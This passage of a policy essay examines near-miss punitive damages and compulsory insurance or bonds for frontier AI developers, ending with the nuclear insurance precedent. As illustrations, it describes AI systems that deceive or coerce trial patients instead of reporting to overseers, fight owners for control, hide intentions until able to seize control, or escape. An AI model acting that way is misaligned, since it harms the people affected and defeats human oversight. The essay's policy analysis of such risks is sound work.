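Robin Hanson and Gabriel Weil try to solve this problem by making the developer pay for the risk of catastrophe after a near miss, an accident small enough to compensate that could easily have become a catastrophe. The developer would pay this on top of compensating its victims for the harm that occurred. Such an award goes well beyond the ordinary multiplier because it charges for a disaster that never happened. The quarry firm's extra $3 million covers three real accidents that nobody made it pay for.

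Weil offered Filan a parallel from criminal law, where attempted murder carries a longer sentence than an assault that caused the same injury. But attempted murder requires intent to kill, and the developer in a near miss may have intended no harm.

### Hanson's formula

Hanson expects near misses to be far more common than a full "foom", which requires a very specific series of events. An AI that is improving itself must find a huge and secret improvement, its values must change, its owners must fail to notice or act, and it must then overcome all resistance. In a near miss, a system might try to hide its plans and get caught, or escape but lack the abilities to do lasting damage. If owners pay more in damages for closer misses, their efforts to avoid near misses should also make the worst case less likely.

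In *Foom Liability*, he proposed this formula for damages:

D = (M + H) × F^N

D is what the developer owes and H is the harm to the victims. Lawmakers choose M, an amount above zero, and F, a number above one. N is how many of these eight conditions helped to cause the harm:

- The AI was improving itself.
- It was acting as an agent.
- It had a wide scope of tasks.
- It deceived people intentionally.
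- Its owners monitored it negligently.
- Its values changed greatly.
- It fought its owners for control of itself.
- It stole property that did not belong to its owners.

Hanson left the values of M and F open to argument. If M is $10 million, F is 3 and the victims suffer $50 million of harm, the formula gives these results:

| Conditions met | Multiplier | Damages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $60 million |
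| 2 | 9 | $540 million |
| 4 | 81 | $4.86 billion |
| 6 | 729 | $43.7 billion |
| 8 | 6,561 | About $394 billion |

M keeps the damages high even if almost nobody gets hurt. If a system met all eight conditions and its owners shut it down after it had done only $1,000 of damage, they would still owe about $65.6 billion, compared with $6.6 million without M.

Hanson wanted a fixed formula so that judges and juries would have less discretion. Weil told Filan that the formula would limit their discretion less than it seems, because many of the conditions are matters of degree. A jury might have to decide whether a system that had rewritten some of its own tools was "self-improving", and with F at 3 that one decision would triple the damages. Weil also saw no good reason to give all eight conditions equal weight. Many AI systems already on sale are agents with a wide scope of tasks, so an ordinary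 accident could meet two conditions and multiply the damages by nine, even if nothing about it pointed towards a catastrophe.

### Weil's formula

Weil would instead have juries estimate the catastrophic risk itself. He relies on strict liability because, under negligence, victims would have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken, and perhaps nobody knows of one. Product liability has a similar problem, because someone hurt by a badly designed product usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. Once the developer was held strictly liable, the jury would add punitive damages for the risk of harms too large to compensate.

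Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. When it can't recruit enough patients honestly, it deceives or coerces people into joining instead of reporting the shortfall to its human overseers. Some of those patients fall ill and sue. The developer presumably thought the system would behave as intended, but could not have been sure that any failure would be this limited.

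Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each plaintiff's punitive damages, S:

S = R × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

R is the expected harm from catastrophes that no court could make the developer pay for. (Weil calls it N, but Hanson uses that letter for his conditions.) C_P is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, and C_T is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. One E term measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and the other measures the same effect for precautions against compensable injuries on average.

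Weil imagines that the clinical-trial system had a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. Eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion, and R is one millionth of that, or $80 billion. If the system did $500,000 of harm to each of 400 patients, their compensatory damages would total $200 million. Each patient would also receive one 400th of R, or $200 million, in punitive damages.

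The E terms are elasticities. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's kind of injury also halve the catastrophic risk, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, the elasticity is 0.2. Suppose that half of the 400 patients fell ill because the system deceived them, with an elasticity of 1, and the others because it misread a dosage table, with an elasticity of 0.2. The average elasticity is 0.6. The deceived patients would share about $66.7 billion of the punitive damages and the others about $13.3 billion, because precautions against deception would reduce the catastrophic risk more.

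However, this part of the formula only divides R among the plaintiffs. If every injury came from the dosage table, E_P would equal E_A, and those patients would share the full $80 billion even though their injuries had little to do with extinction. Courts would need another rule to exclude such accidents.

The formula does reward the right precautions. If the developer cut the chance of extinction to one in two million, its punitive damages would fall by $40 billion, even if just as many patients got hurt. Halving the injuries without reducing the chance of extinction would save it only $100 million in compensation.

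The size of the award depends heavily on how courts measure C_T. Suppose the trial had a 10% chance of causing the $200 million in compensable harm. The developer's expected compensable harm before release was then $20 million. Using that figure in the formula raises the total punitive damages to $800 billion. The developer would pay that one time in ten, or $80 billion on average, which equals R. Weil defines C_T as expected harm but then suggests estimating it from the harm the system actually did. Using the actual $200 million would make the award $80 billion and the average payment only $8 billion.

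American tort law would also have to value lives differently. Weil told Filan that in almost every state, relatives can sue for their own losses from a death, but nobody can sue for the value of the life to the person who died. A quick and painless extinction would leave no relatives, so damages under this rule would be zero. Weil doubted that courts would take the rule that far, but he wants legislatures to change it.

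### How much risk can near-miss damages cover?

Both plans assume that a system capable of causing a catastrophe is likely to cause a smaller, related accident first. The accident doesn't have to happen for the plans to work, because a developer that expects one will try to prevent it. Weil described two kinds of accident to Filan. A system with narrow or short-term goals might not care about getting caught, and a more ambitious one might try to take control and fail. But a system that could hide its intentions might do nothing suspicious until it could take control. Weil said he didn't know how likely different kinds of harm were, or whether some catastrophes would come without near misses. In an online discussion, he conceded that his plan wouldn't work very well if developers expected such warnings to be rare. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) also warned that harms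 correlated with uninsurable risks might be hard to find.

Even if near misses are common, the developer's wealth limits what they can achieve. The following arithmetic is neither Hanson's nor Weil's. Let n be the chance that a system causes a near miss and that someone then sues successfully. Both have to happen, and Hugging Face chose not to sue after OpenAI's agents attacked it in 2026. For the developer to pay R on average, the award must be R/n. It can't pay more than its assets, y, so near-miss damages cover the whole catastrophic risk only if:

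R/n ≤ y

If the developer owns $500 billion and n is 10%, R can be at most $50 billion. Dividing that by $80 quadrillion, the value of all human lives, gives an extinction probability of about one in 1.6 million. The table shows the highest extinction probability that near-miss damages could cover for other values of y and n.

| Money available | n = 10% | n = 50% | n = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $237 billion (Anthropic's cash, short-term investments and share sales) | 1 in 3.4 million | 1 in 680,000 | 1 in 340,000 |
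| $500 billion | 1 in 1.6 million | 1 in 320,000 | 1 in 160,000 |
| $1.1 trillion (surplus of all American property and casualty insurers) | 1 in 730,000 | 1 in 150,000 | 1 in 73,000 |

These limits are slightly too generous, because the developer must also pay ordinary compensation. Counting future generations would lower them much further.

People who worry about extinction often have far higher probabilities in mind. Filan mentioned that many put the chance of doom from AI above 10%, although that covers AI development as a whole rather than a single system. If one system had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing extinction, R would be $80 trillion. The developer with $500 billion would expect to pay $50 billion, or 1/1,600 of R. Reducing the chance to one in 10,000 would prevent $72 trillion of expected harm but save the developer nothing, because a near miss would still bankrupt it.

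Near-miss damages could nevertheless deter developers much more than compensation alone. If a clinical trial has a 10% chance of going wrong and causing $200 million of harm, a developer that pays only compensation expects to lose $20 million. Damages large enough to bankrupt the developer would raise that expected loss to $50 billion. The developer would then have a strong reason to prevent the near miss, and its precautions may reduce the larger danger too.

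Punitive damages could also cover a higher probability of catastrophe if humanity would survive it. If a catastrophe killed a million people, at a cost of $10 trillion, courts could charge the same developer in full for a risk of up to one in 200. Compulsory insurance could increase the money available, but doubling the money would only double the probability covered.

### Fault and the Constitution

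American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, which Ramakrishnan quotes, requires conduct that is "outrageous" because of an evil motive or reckless indifference to other people's rights. A developer that had tested its system carefully and released it in good faith would probably not owe punitive damages.

Weil wants to drop this requirement, and economic theory supports him. Calandrillo (2012) argued that courts must award punitive damages even without egregious behaviour if the defendant has escaped liability before, whether on purpose or by luck. But Weil told Filan that courts were unlikely to agree, since they hadn't followed Polinsky and Shavell either. Many lawyers think punitive damages should express society's disapproval, so they object to imposing them on a company that did nothing outrageous. A state legislature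 could remove the requirement, but Weil acknowledged that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue.

The requirement may be a smaller obstacle in the worst cases. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would invite punitive damages if it defended releasing a dangerous model by saying it couldn't reduce the risk.

His argument about insolvency also supports keeping some test of fault. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. One has a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, and the other is more profitable but has a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion. Under strict liability the developer chooses the second, because either accident would bankrupt it. Under negligence, a developer that chose the safer release might persuade a jury that it had taken reasonable care. The same reasoning applies to near-miss damages that would exceed a developer's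 assets. If only reckless companies had to pay them, a developer could avoid bankruptcy by not being reckless, though it would then pay nothing for the risk that remained.

A further problem is that the US Supreme Court limits punitive damages under the Constitution's Due Process Clause. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it rejected a $145 million punitive award on top of $1 million in compensation, and wrote that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive damages to compensation would be acceptable. When all 400 clinical-trial patients shared R equally, Weil's formula gave each of them punitive damages of 400 times the compensation. At a ratio of nine to one, each would receive $4.5 million in punitive damages, for a total of $1.8 billion, or about 2% of R.

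Supreme Court precedent gives some support for punishing a near miss. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court upheld a $10 million punitive award on actual damages of only $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court explained that the potential harm weighed against a punitive award is harm to the plaintiff. It also held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit. Almost all the harm in Weil's calculation would fall on such people.

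Trout objects that Weil's use of punitive damages would be unprecedented, might violate due process and would require a major change to all of tort law. Weil expects the effects outside AI to be small, because regulation already displaces lawsuits in many other fields with catastrophic risks. He also thinks a statute might satisfy much of the Court's concern about fair notice, since companies would know about the damages in advance. A statute would not remove the limit on punishing harm to people other than the plaintiff, which is probably the harder problem for his plan.

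### Putting a number on a disaster that did not happen

Juries already set damages for pain and suffering, but in a near-miss case they would have to estimate the probability of an event that has never occurred. Weil suggests basing the estimate on tests of the model. For each route to catastrophe, evaluators would estimate the chance that the model could take it, and then the chance that it would if it could. If those chances were 1% and one in 10,000, that route would carry a one-in-a-million risk. Adding up the expected harm from the routes they identify would give a minimum for R, because they may have missed some. Weil names METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models, as possible evaluators.

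The jury would have to ignore what the accident revealed. A near miss makes it more likely that the system had a serious fault, but it also makes a catastrophe from that system less likely, because the developer will probably withdraw it. Weil would have the jury use the risk that a reasonable person would have estimated at the time of training or release, given what the developer knew or should have known. A company that avoided testing could still owe damages for a danger it should have discovered.

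One reasonable expert might still put the chance of extinction at one in 10 million and another at one in 10,000. R would be $8 billion under the first estimate and $8 trillion under the second. Trout expects such estimates to be ad hoc and to vary widely, and he thinks courts would fail to use all the available information. He would rather charge developers a fee before training, based on a survey of experts.

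Weil's answer, as he told Filan, is that regulators need to know even more, since they must also choose the precautions. But a regulator can sometimes act without a precise probability. If protecting a model from theft is worth the cost whether the chance of extinction is one in 10,000 or one in 10 million, a regulator can require the protection without deciding which estimate is right, while a jury setting near-miss damages has to decide.

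Filan suggested a compromise between the two plans, a simple formula that would approximate Weil's but leave juries little discretion. Weil agreed this would be really valuable. He thought judges were unlikely to impose such a formula on juries, although a legislature could, and he didn't believe the technical knowledge needed for a good one existed yet.

### Avoiding the award without reducing the danger

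A developer can reduce the near-miss damages it pays by making a catastrophe less likely or by getting rid of the small accidents that lead to lawsuits. For example, it might train a system out of the clumsy lies that people notice while leaving it able to tell more skilful ones.

Suppose that R is $40 billion and n is 10%, so the right award is $400 billion. A developer with $500 billion could pay it, and its expected loss would be $40 billion. If the developer then reduced n to 1% without making extinction any less likely, the right award would rise to $4 trillion. The developer could pay only $500 billion of that, so hiding the problem would have cut its expected loss by $35 billion, to $5 billion.

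Weil told Filan he worried about this. His elasticity weights help when a developer prevents injuries that have little to do with catastrophe, because most of the punitive damages fall on other cases. But they can't help if the developer eliminates the most revealing accidents, because then nobody sues.

Trout also doubts that the threat of punitive damages would make developers more careful, because it is an indirect and noisy signal. They might find it less risky to invest in strong legal teams than in safety. In the example with a $400 billion award, a $100 million research project that cut the risk of extinction by a fifth would save the developer $8 billion on average, but only if the court recognised the improvement. Lawyers who cut the chance of losing by a fifth would save as much. The developer would need to hire them only after a near miss, so if they also charged $100 million,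 they would cost $10 million on average. With this much at stake, however, a sensible company would pay for both. Trout's criticism is most persuasive if courts can't tell a safer system from a more dangerous one.

### Who should receive the money?

A patient who suffered $500,000 of harm and received $200 million would have a windfall. The money is meant to make developers careful, so it doesn't all have to go to the victims. Weil proposes putting part of it into an AI safety fund. In a June 2024 addition to *Foom Liability*, Hanson wrote that the excess should go to "a much more diffuse recipient".

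Diverting punitive damages to a fund could encourage low settlements. If the fund took 90% of the patient's punitive damages, the patient would keep $20.5 million, including compensation, while the developer would pay $200.5 million. Both would do better by settling for $50 million before trial, and the developer would pay a quarter of what the formula required. A legislature could prevent this by giving the fund a share of settlements too.

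Near-miss damages have attracted some support. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) recommended expanding punitive damages to deal with catastrophic, uninsurable risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is narrower. Its model bill would make frontier developers strictly liable only after a catastrophe involving at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The institute's summary lists civil penalties but no extra damages for near misses. If 400 patients fell ill in Weil's clinical trial and none died, they would have to rely on existing law.

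## Would compulsory insurance or a bond make developers careful?

A court can't collect more in near-miss damages than the developer owns. Compulsory insurance works around that limit by charging the developer every year for a loss it could never pay all at once. An insurer that accepts a 0.1% yearly chance of paying out $100 billion will pay out $100 million a year on average, so it must charge at least that much. If a new safeguard halves the risk and the insurer can tell, the developer saves $50 million that year, even if no accident would have happened without the safeguard.

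A company that couldn't pay for the harm from an accident has no reason to buy liability insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of someone who owns $10,000 and has a 10% chance of doing $50,000 of harm. Without insurance, he expects to lose $1,000. If he pays $100 for $1,000 of cover, he still loses his remaining $9,900 after an accident, so his expected cost rises to $1,090. The policy benefits only his victims, so he won't buy it unless the law requires him to.

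### Minimum assets and minimum cover

Shavell compared two laws that deal with this problem. A minimum asset requirement bars anyone who owns less than a set amount from a dangerous activity. Compulsory insurance lets people take part if their assets and insurance cover together reach the set amount. In his model, the government can see what people own but not how careful they are.

The asset requirement keeps out the people with the least to lose, who would take the least care, but it doesn't make anybody else more careful. It also excludes some poor people whose activity is worth its risks, so the best requirement is always lower than the possible harm. If the average gain from the activity is at least as large as the expected harm when nobody takes care, the best policy is no asset requirement.

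Insurance can make people more careful if the premium falls when they reduce the risk. Suppose someone with $100,000 has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of harm. Uninsured, he expects to lose $1,000, and cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves him $100. With $500,000 of cover, he pays a $5,000 premium, and the same cut lowers it by $500. Shavell finds that when insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement always does better than the best asset requirement, because people take more care and need only enough money for the premium. Requiring full cover may still exclude some people who can't afford it, but a firm can often borrow against its expected profits, so he thinks full cover is desirable for firms that endanger outsiders.

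If insurers can't observe how careful policyholders are, premiums don't fall when they take more care, so insurance makes them less careful, an effect called moral hazard. Someone with $200,000 who faces a $100,000 claim has less reason to be careful if his insurer will pay $80,000 of it. If the claim is $1 million, he will lose everything with or without insurance, but after paying a $30,000 premium he has only $170,000 to lose.

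One of Shavell's examples, restated here in millions of dollars, shows how an insurance requirement can make a firm less careful. A firm owns $50 million and could do $100 million of harm. By spending $2.49 million on care, it can cut the chance of an accident from 15% to 10%. This cuts its expected loss by 5% of $50 million, or $2.5 million, so it takes care. If the law demands $100 million in assets and cover combined, even a careful firm must pay a premium of about $5.6 million. It then has only $44.4 million left to lose, and care cuts its expected loss by only $2.2 million, so it stops taking care. The insurer foresees this and charges about $8.8 million. A law that only required the firm to own $50 million would have kept it careful. In this example care was barely worth its cost to begin with, but the result shows why an insurer needs to know what happens inside a company.

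### Bonds

A bond works more like an asset requirement. The developer deposits its own money with the government or a trustee and forfeits it if harm occurs. It can't pay the money out as dividends or lose it to other creditors, so if Anthropic posted a bond, its victims wouldn't have to share it with its suppliers. Nobody has to monitor how careful the developer is, because it always has the whole bond at stake.

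The law could also make a company forfeit its bond after an official finding of harm, without waiting for a lawsuit. If victims successfully sue half the time, a company with $20 billion in the bank expects to lose $10 billion when it causes a catastrophe, compared with the full $20 billion if it has posted that money as a bond it must always forfeit.

A bond's main drawback is that it ties up the developer's money. Suppose a trustee invests the $20 billion in government debt at 4%, and the developer could have earned 10% by investing it in its own business. The bond then costs the developer $1.2 billion a year. If the yearly chance of a total loss is 0.1%, the expected cost of $20 billion of insurance is only $20 million a year. An insurer has to hold capital too, but the same capital can back policies on ships and hurricanes, which are unlikely to produce large claims in the same year.

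A small developer with a safe product might therefore be able to afford insurance but not a bond. A rich developer could post the bond easily, but the bond would make it no more careful if it already expected to lose that $20 billion in court. A bond also doesn't require anyone other than the developer to assess the risk, and a founder who is sure that nothing will go wrong expects to get the money back. If he had to borrow the money, however, the lender would want to assess the risk too, and the bond would begin to work like insurance.

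### How much difference would cover make?

The figures below use the invented formula from the earlier $10 trillion example to give a rough idea of what insurance might do for AI. They assume that victims successfully sue half the time and that the insurer can observe care perfectly.

| Developer's own assets | Chance of catastrophe with no cover | With $20 billion of cover | With $100 billion of cover |
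|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,050 | 1 in 5,050 |
| $500 billion | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 26,000 | 1 in 30,000 |

Insurance makes the small developer far safer and the rich one only slightly safer. Both still pose a risk far above the one-in-a-million level that would be best for society.

The kind of law Shavell studied might not affect a rich developer, because a firm that already owns the required amount doesn't need to buy insurance. Anthropic, with $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, could meet a $100 billion requirement without it. Making such a company insure requires a different justification, which Trout offers.

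### Trout's case for a mandate

Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sells AI insurance and could benefit from compulsory insurance, but it didn't fund his December 2025 study. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported the study.

Trout's framework compares a firm's care before and after it buys insurance. If the firm was already taking the right amount of care, insurance can't improve on it, and moral hazard may reduce it. If the firm was taking far too little, an insurer that inspects it, sets conditions and turns away bad risks may add more care than moral hazard removes. Trout calls this a net regulatory effect. He thinks there is plenty of room for it in frontier AI, even though most large developers could pay a $20 billion bill.

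One reason is that rivals can copy safety research. In the earlier example, each of five developers would gain only $15 million from a shared safeguard. An insurer that covered all five would gain the whole $75 million in lower expected claims, as long as it didn't have to cut premiums straight away.

An insurer also has no stake in which of its clients builds the most powerful AI first, so it can demand the same minimum safeguards from all of them. A developer in that race may put off work on rare disasters because other research will bring in customers sooner. Trout concedes that accurate premiums alone wouldn't correct the effects of the race. Insurers would also have to write safety codes, pay for research or refuse cover, and even then he expects them to guarantee only a minimum level of safety.

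A disaster at one AI developer could also turn the public against all the others, so each has an incentive to save money on safety and rely on the rest to be careful. Trout suggests that a common insurer could police this.

He sees much less need to make developers insure against small accidents that hurt their own customers. Customers can switch to a more reliable product, and insurers already sell policies for such accidents without a mandate. Shavell likewise thought insurance and asset requirements tend to be undesirable when a firm's victims are its customers, because customers who know the risks will pay more for a safer product.

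### When do insurers reduce harm?

The evidence that insurers make their clients safer is mixed. Trout cites an American study in which drivers who let their insurer monitor them were already safer than average and then became 30% safer. People in the industry told him that policies with limits above about $100 million receive disproportionate attention. An insurer can adjust its prices for small, frequent risks after claims come in, but it has to study a catastrophic risk before it sells a policy, although it may decide not to sell one.

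Insurers can also save money without making anyone safer. They cover a client's liability, so they gain if the client's lawyers keep damaging evidence out of court. Trout considers this the most severe way regulation by insurance can fail. He favours clear and strict liability partly because it leaves lawyers less to argue about, which makes preventing accidents the better investment.

Insurers find it especially hard to manage risks when the harm appears long after the decisions that caused it. Asbestos exposure in the 1950s and 1960s led to lawsuits decades later, when many of the people who had made the original decisions were gone. Risks from crime and new technology are also hard to manage, because criminals and engineers change their methods. A terrorist attack carried out with an AI model's help would involve both, so insurers might do less to prevent it than to prevent an accident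 during testing.

Insurers have also overlooked some dangers entirely. Trout finds that they price uncertain risks fairly well once they identify them, but the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long COVID-19 lockdowns caught them unprepared. He points out that governments and markets didn't foresee these events either.

### A mutual owned by rivals

Trout wants to require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes that most policies exclude. He would encourage them to use one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. Each developer would then lose money if another caused a disaster, and each would have a vote on how the mutual was run. Engineers at rival companies are also harder to fool than an ordinary insurer's staff.

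One proposal would bar developers from using pure captives. A pure captive is an insurer owned by the company it insures, so the losses stay with the developer, and its own subsidiary judges how dangerous the developer is. A mutual is also owned by the companies it insures, but each member has to convince its competitors that it is safe.

A mutual would also have weaknesses. Its money would come mainly from its members, and a catastrophe that turned the public against AI would hurt all of them just when the mutual needed to collect from them. Established developers might also vote for lax rules that suited them all, or for rules that kept out new competitors. Trout proposes that the government approve the arrangement and protect it from antitrust law on safety matters, which makes government oversight more important.

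The mandate could also do harm if lawmakers paired it with a cap on liability. In earlier work, Trout argued that developers' liability for certain catastrophes should be strict but limited. A limit makes the risk easier to insure, but it also reduces how much a rich company stands to lose. In the table above, the developer with $500 billion and no insurance has a 1-in-25,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If the law capped that developer's liability at $20 billion and the developer insured that amount, the same formula gives a chance of 1 in 1,000. The insurer's inspections and research would have to bring the chance back down to 1 in 25,000 to offset the increase.

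### What insurers were selling

In late 2025, Trout found that few policies mentioned AI. A developer might still have had some protection under three ordinary kinds of policy. Technology errors and omissions policies cover faulty products and advice, general liability policies cover injuries and property damage, and some cyber policies might cover a security flaw that an AI agent introduced. Insurance brokers expected these policies to pay for most AI harms seen so far, such as invented facts and copyright violations. Courts also tend to favour the policyholder when a policy is unclear.

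In November 2025, insurers were beginning to write AI exclusions into their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, was about to introduce exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Meanwhile, start-ups such as Armilla AI and Testudo, and established insurers such as Munich Re and Chubb, were offering insurance designed for AI, but it covered only small and medium-sized accidents affecting customers.

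Catastrophes were largely uninsured. According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly excluded warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Many also limited the payment for any single mistake. If a company with a $5 million limit per claim exposed 100,000 customers' data and faced 50 lawsuits, its insurer would pay at most $5 million for all of them combined.

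Anthropic's warnings to investors about insurance in November 2026 gave little sign that this had changed for frontier developers.

### The price of $100 billion of cover

A developer would pay far more than the $100 million expected cost of the policy described at the start of this section, because someone must also keep $100 billion ready to pay a claim. The world's reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, had roughly $700 billion of capital at the end of 2024, so this policy would put about a seventh of it at risk. The policy would also be five times the most coverage that Trout thinks one company can buy.

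If insurers set aside the full $100 billion and their investors want six percentage points more than the reserves earn, the capital costs $6 billion a year, or 60 times the expected loss of $100 million. Spreading the risk among many insurers would reduce this cost, but uncertainty about AI would raise it. A developer that halved its risk would cut the expected loss by $50 million, less than 1% of a $6.1 billion premium. An insurer that couldn't tell a 0.1% risk from a 0.05% risk wouldn't offer even that discount.

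Ordinary insurance regulation might not ensure that the insurer could pay. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a year with 99.5% confidence, which means preparing for a loss that happens once in 200 years, but this loss happens only once in 1,000 years. A specialised insurer that sold only this policy could therefore meet the requirement with almost no capital, and would be as unable to pay as the developer it insured. Compulsory insurance would need a stricter capital rule.

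In 2023, Peter McCluskey, who blogs at Bayesian Investor, proposed that the most ambitious AI companies worldwide be required to insure against something like $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. He had first thought Hanson's plan was close to a ban, but he changed his mind, partly because he expected whoever had to pay for accidents to study the risks more carefully than politicians would.

| Outcome | McCluskey's probability |
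|---|---|
| Insurers are reluctant to sell cover, and the rule becomes a permanent ban | 5% |
| Some developers evade the rule, others postpone risky training, and safety researchers gain perhaps one to five years | 55% |
| Insurers sell cover at falling prices, safety research grows, and advanced AI arrives a year or two later | 10% |
| Only a few large companies can afford to continue | 10% |
| Companies press ahead despite the cost | 20% |

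He gave the whole idea about a 5% chance of an important safety benefit and thought that was enough to make it worth trying. These numbers are one person's intuitions, but they are based on two practical problems. Some countries might let weak insurers sell policies that would never pay, and companies might ignore the rule if they could insure themselves. Trout's ban on captives deals with the second problem.

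The leading developers have also become much richer since McCluskey wrote. A $6.1 billion premium would be less than 5% of Anthropic's cash and short-term investments, so it would be far from a ban for that company. It could still stop a start-up that had raised $1 billion.

### The state and the risk of extinction

Governments often end up paying for disasters that private insurers won't cover. Trout describes how affordable terrorism insurance disappeared after the 2001 attacks, until the US government agreed to reinsure the companies that sold it. With a similar promise for AI, insurers might agree to cover the first $20 billion of a catastrophe while the government covered losses above that.

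But the state would need to charge for this protection. If it covered the next $80 billion free, the developer would have no financial reason to prevent losses in that range. Governments have struggled to set such prices. The American terrorism programme charges an essentially flat rate, and only after an attack. Trout cites evidence that it has made insurers less careful than similar programmes have in other developed countries. The federal flood insurance programme has also had trouble with pricing.

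No policy, private or public, could pay anyone after human extinction, so Trout relies on the overlap between extinction risk and the risk of survivable catastrophes. McCluskey, who made a similar argument, worried less about a company that believed it had a 5% chance of killing everyone, because it would already have a strong reason to stop. He worried more about an overconfident company whose insurer saw a 5% chance of a minor war when he saw a 5% chance that everyone would die. For $100 billion of cover, that insurer would have to charge at least $5 billion, which might stop the project even though the insurer had never considered extinction. But if a system seemed likely to behave well until it could kill everyone, the insurer would see little risk of a smaller disaster and would charge very little.

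The state could instead charge developers in advance for the risk of extinction, so that the charge wouldn't depend on anyone surviving to sue. Trout acknowledges that such a premium would really be a Pigouvian tax, and he would spend the money on safety and on managing the disruption that AI causes. If the tax used the same value for human lives as the near-miss examples, the charge for a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction would be $8 trillion. No developer could pay that, so the tax would effectively ban any system that officials considered that dangerous.

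## What happened when other hazardous industries had to insure?

Lawmakers required insurance or similar security in other industries long before anyone proposed it for AI. American reactor owners have had to insure against accidents since 1957, and in 2002 Texas began requiring a bond or similar security from all its oil and gas operators. Cyber insurance grew without a general mandate, as companies that stored personal data sought protection against lawsuits. Of the three cases, the evidence that a requirement reduced harm is clearest for Texas, but oil wells are the least like frontier AI.

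### Nuclear power

Utilities in the 1950s largely refused to build reactors unless they could get affordable insurance, and little was on offer. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to get the industry started. Reactor owners must now buy private insurance and share the cost of any larger accident, but the law caps what they can owe in total. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives these amounts for an accident at one large reactor:

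| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Site policy | Private insurers | $500 million |
| Industry pool | Owners of all 95 covered reactors | $15.0 billion |
| 5% surcharge on the pool | The same owners | About $0.75 billion |
| Losses above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No set amount |

The site policy is sold by American Nuclear Insurers, a group of insurance companies. It covers every reactor on a site, and its $500 million limit applies over the site's whole lifetime. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Owners pay into the industry pool only after an accident has used up the site policy. Each then owes up to $158 million per reactor before the surcharge, but no more than $24.7 million a year, so collecting the full amount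 would take more than six years.

Suppose a company with one reactor causes $10 billion of damage. Its insurer pays $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors split the remaining $9.5 billion at $100 million per reactor. The company at fault pays 1% of the damage, the same as any other owner of one reactor. It also loses its reactor, but its liability to the public gives it little reason to be more careful than other owners. The pool does, however, give every owner a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. The industry has its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which visits plants and shares good practice among them.

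The law also channels liability to the reactor's owner. If a faulty valve causes a leak, the neighbours don't have to work out whether the valve's maker, the builder or the owner was careless, because the owner must pay either way. After a severe release, the owner must also give up most of its legal defences. Channelling would therefore spare victims of an AI accident much of the difficulty of proving who was responsible.

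Owners need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to build and run a reactor, so liability has never been the only control. Contractors at the Energy Department's nuclear sites bear even less of the cost of an accident, because the government pays for their liability, up to $16.6 billion per accident in the United States. But the government can fine them for breaking safety rules.

Only the first layer of coverage has ever paid out. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, insurers had $140 million available. They advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, compensated more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, they had paid about $71 million, including legal costs. The accident tested how quickly insurers could pay, but the claims were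 too small to reach the industry pool.

Critics call the cap a subsidy because reactor owners escape part of the cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims are assured of compensation, perhaps sooner than through ordinary lawsuits. Both claims can be true, and the size of the subsidy depends on how likely a huge accident is. If a reactor had a one-in-100,000 chance each year of doing $90 billion of damage, the $73.7 billion above the cap would be an expected cost of $737,000 a year, about two-thirds of the average premium for a one-reactor site. With a one-in-a-million chance, it would be $73,700. Abolishing the cap would shift only part of this cost to owners, since few of them could pay $90 billion.

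When three reactors at Fukushima released radiation in 2011, Japanese law made the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company, liable without limit, but the government still had to provide money. Damages have exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The Service calculates that liability for a similar accident at an American site would be capped at $47.8 billion, because the pool would pay separately for each reactor. Unlimited liability didn't prevent the Fukushima accident or produce enough money to pay for it, but one accident can't show whether a cap would have made the company less careful.

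Nuclear insurers seem to have judged the risk fairly well. Trout cites a 1981 study of their premiums, which implied that they expected serious core damage about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. The latest government-commissioned estimate at the time was once in 20,000 years, and a 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. Insurers also inspect each site and can add a surcharge based on what they find. Their ratings correlate with the regulator's reports.

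Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that critical safety incidents at American reactors have fallen more than tenfold, and gives insurers part of the credit. Their contribution is hard to separate from that of government inspectors, whom the same plants had to satisfy. Insurers also had little at stake in the very worst accidents, because their payouts are capped and the cap has not risen substantially since 1957, after adjusting for inflation.

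### Oil and gas wells in Texas

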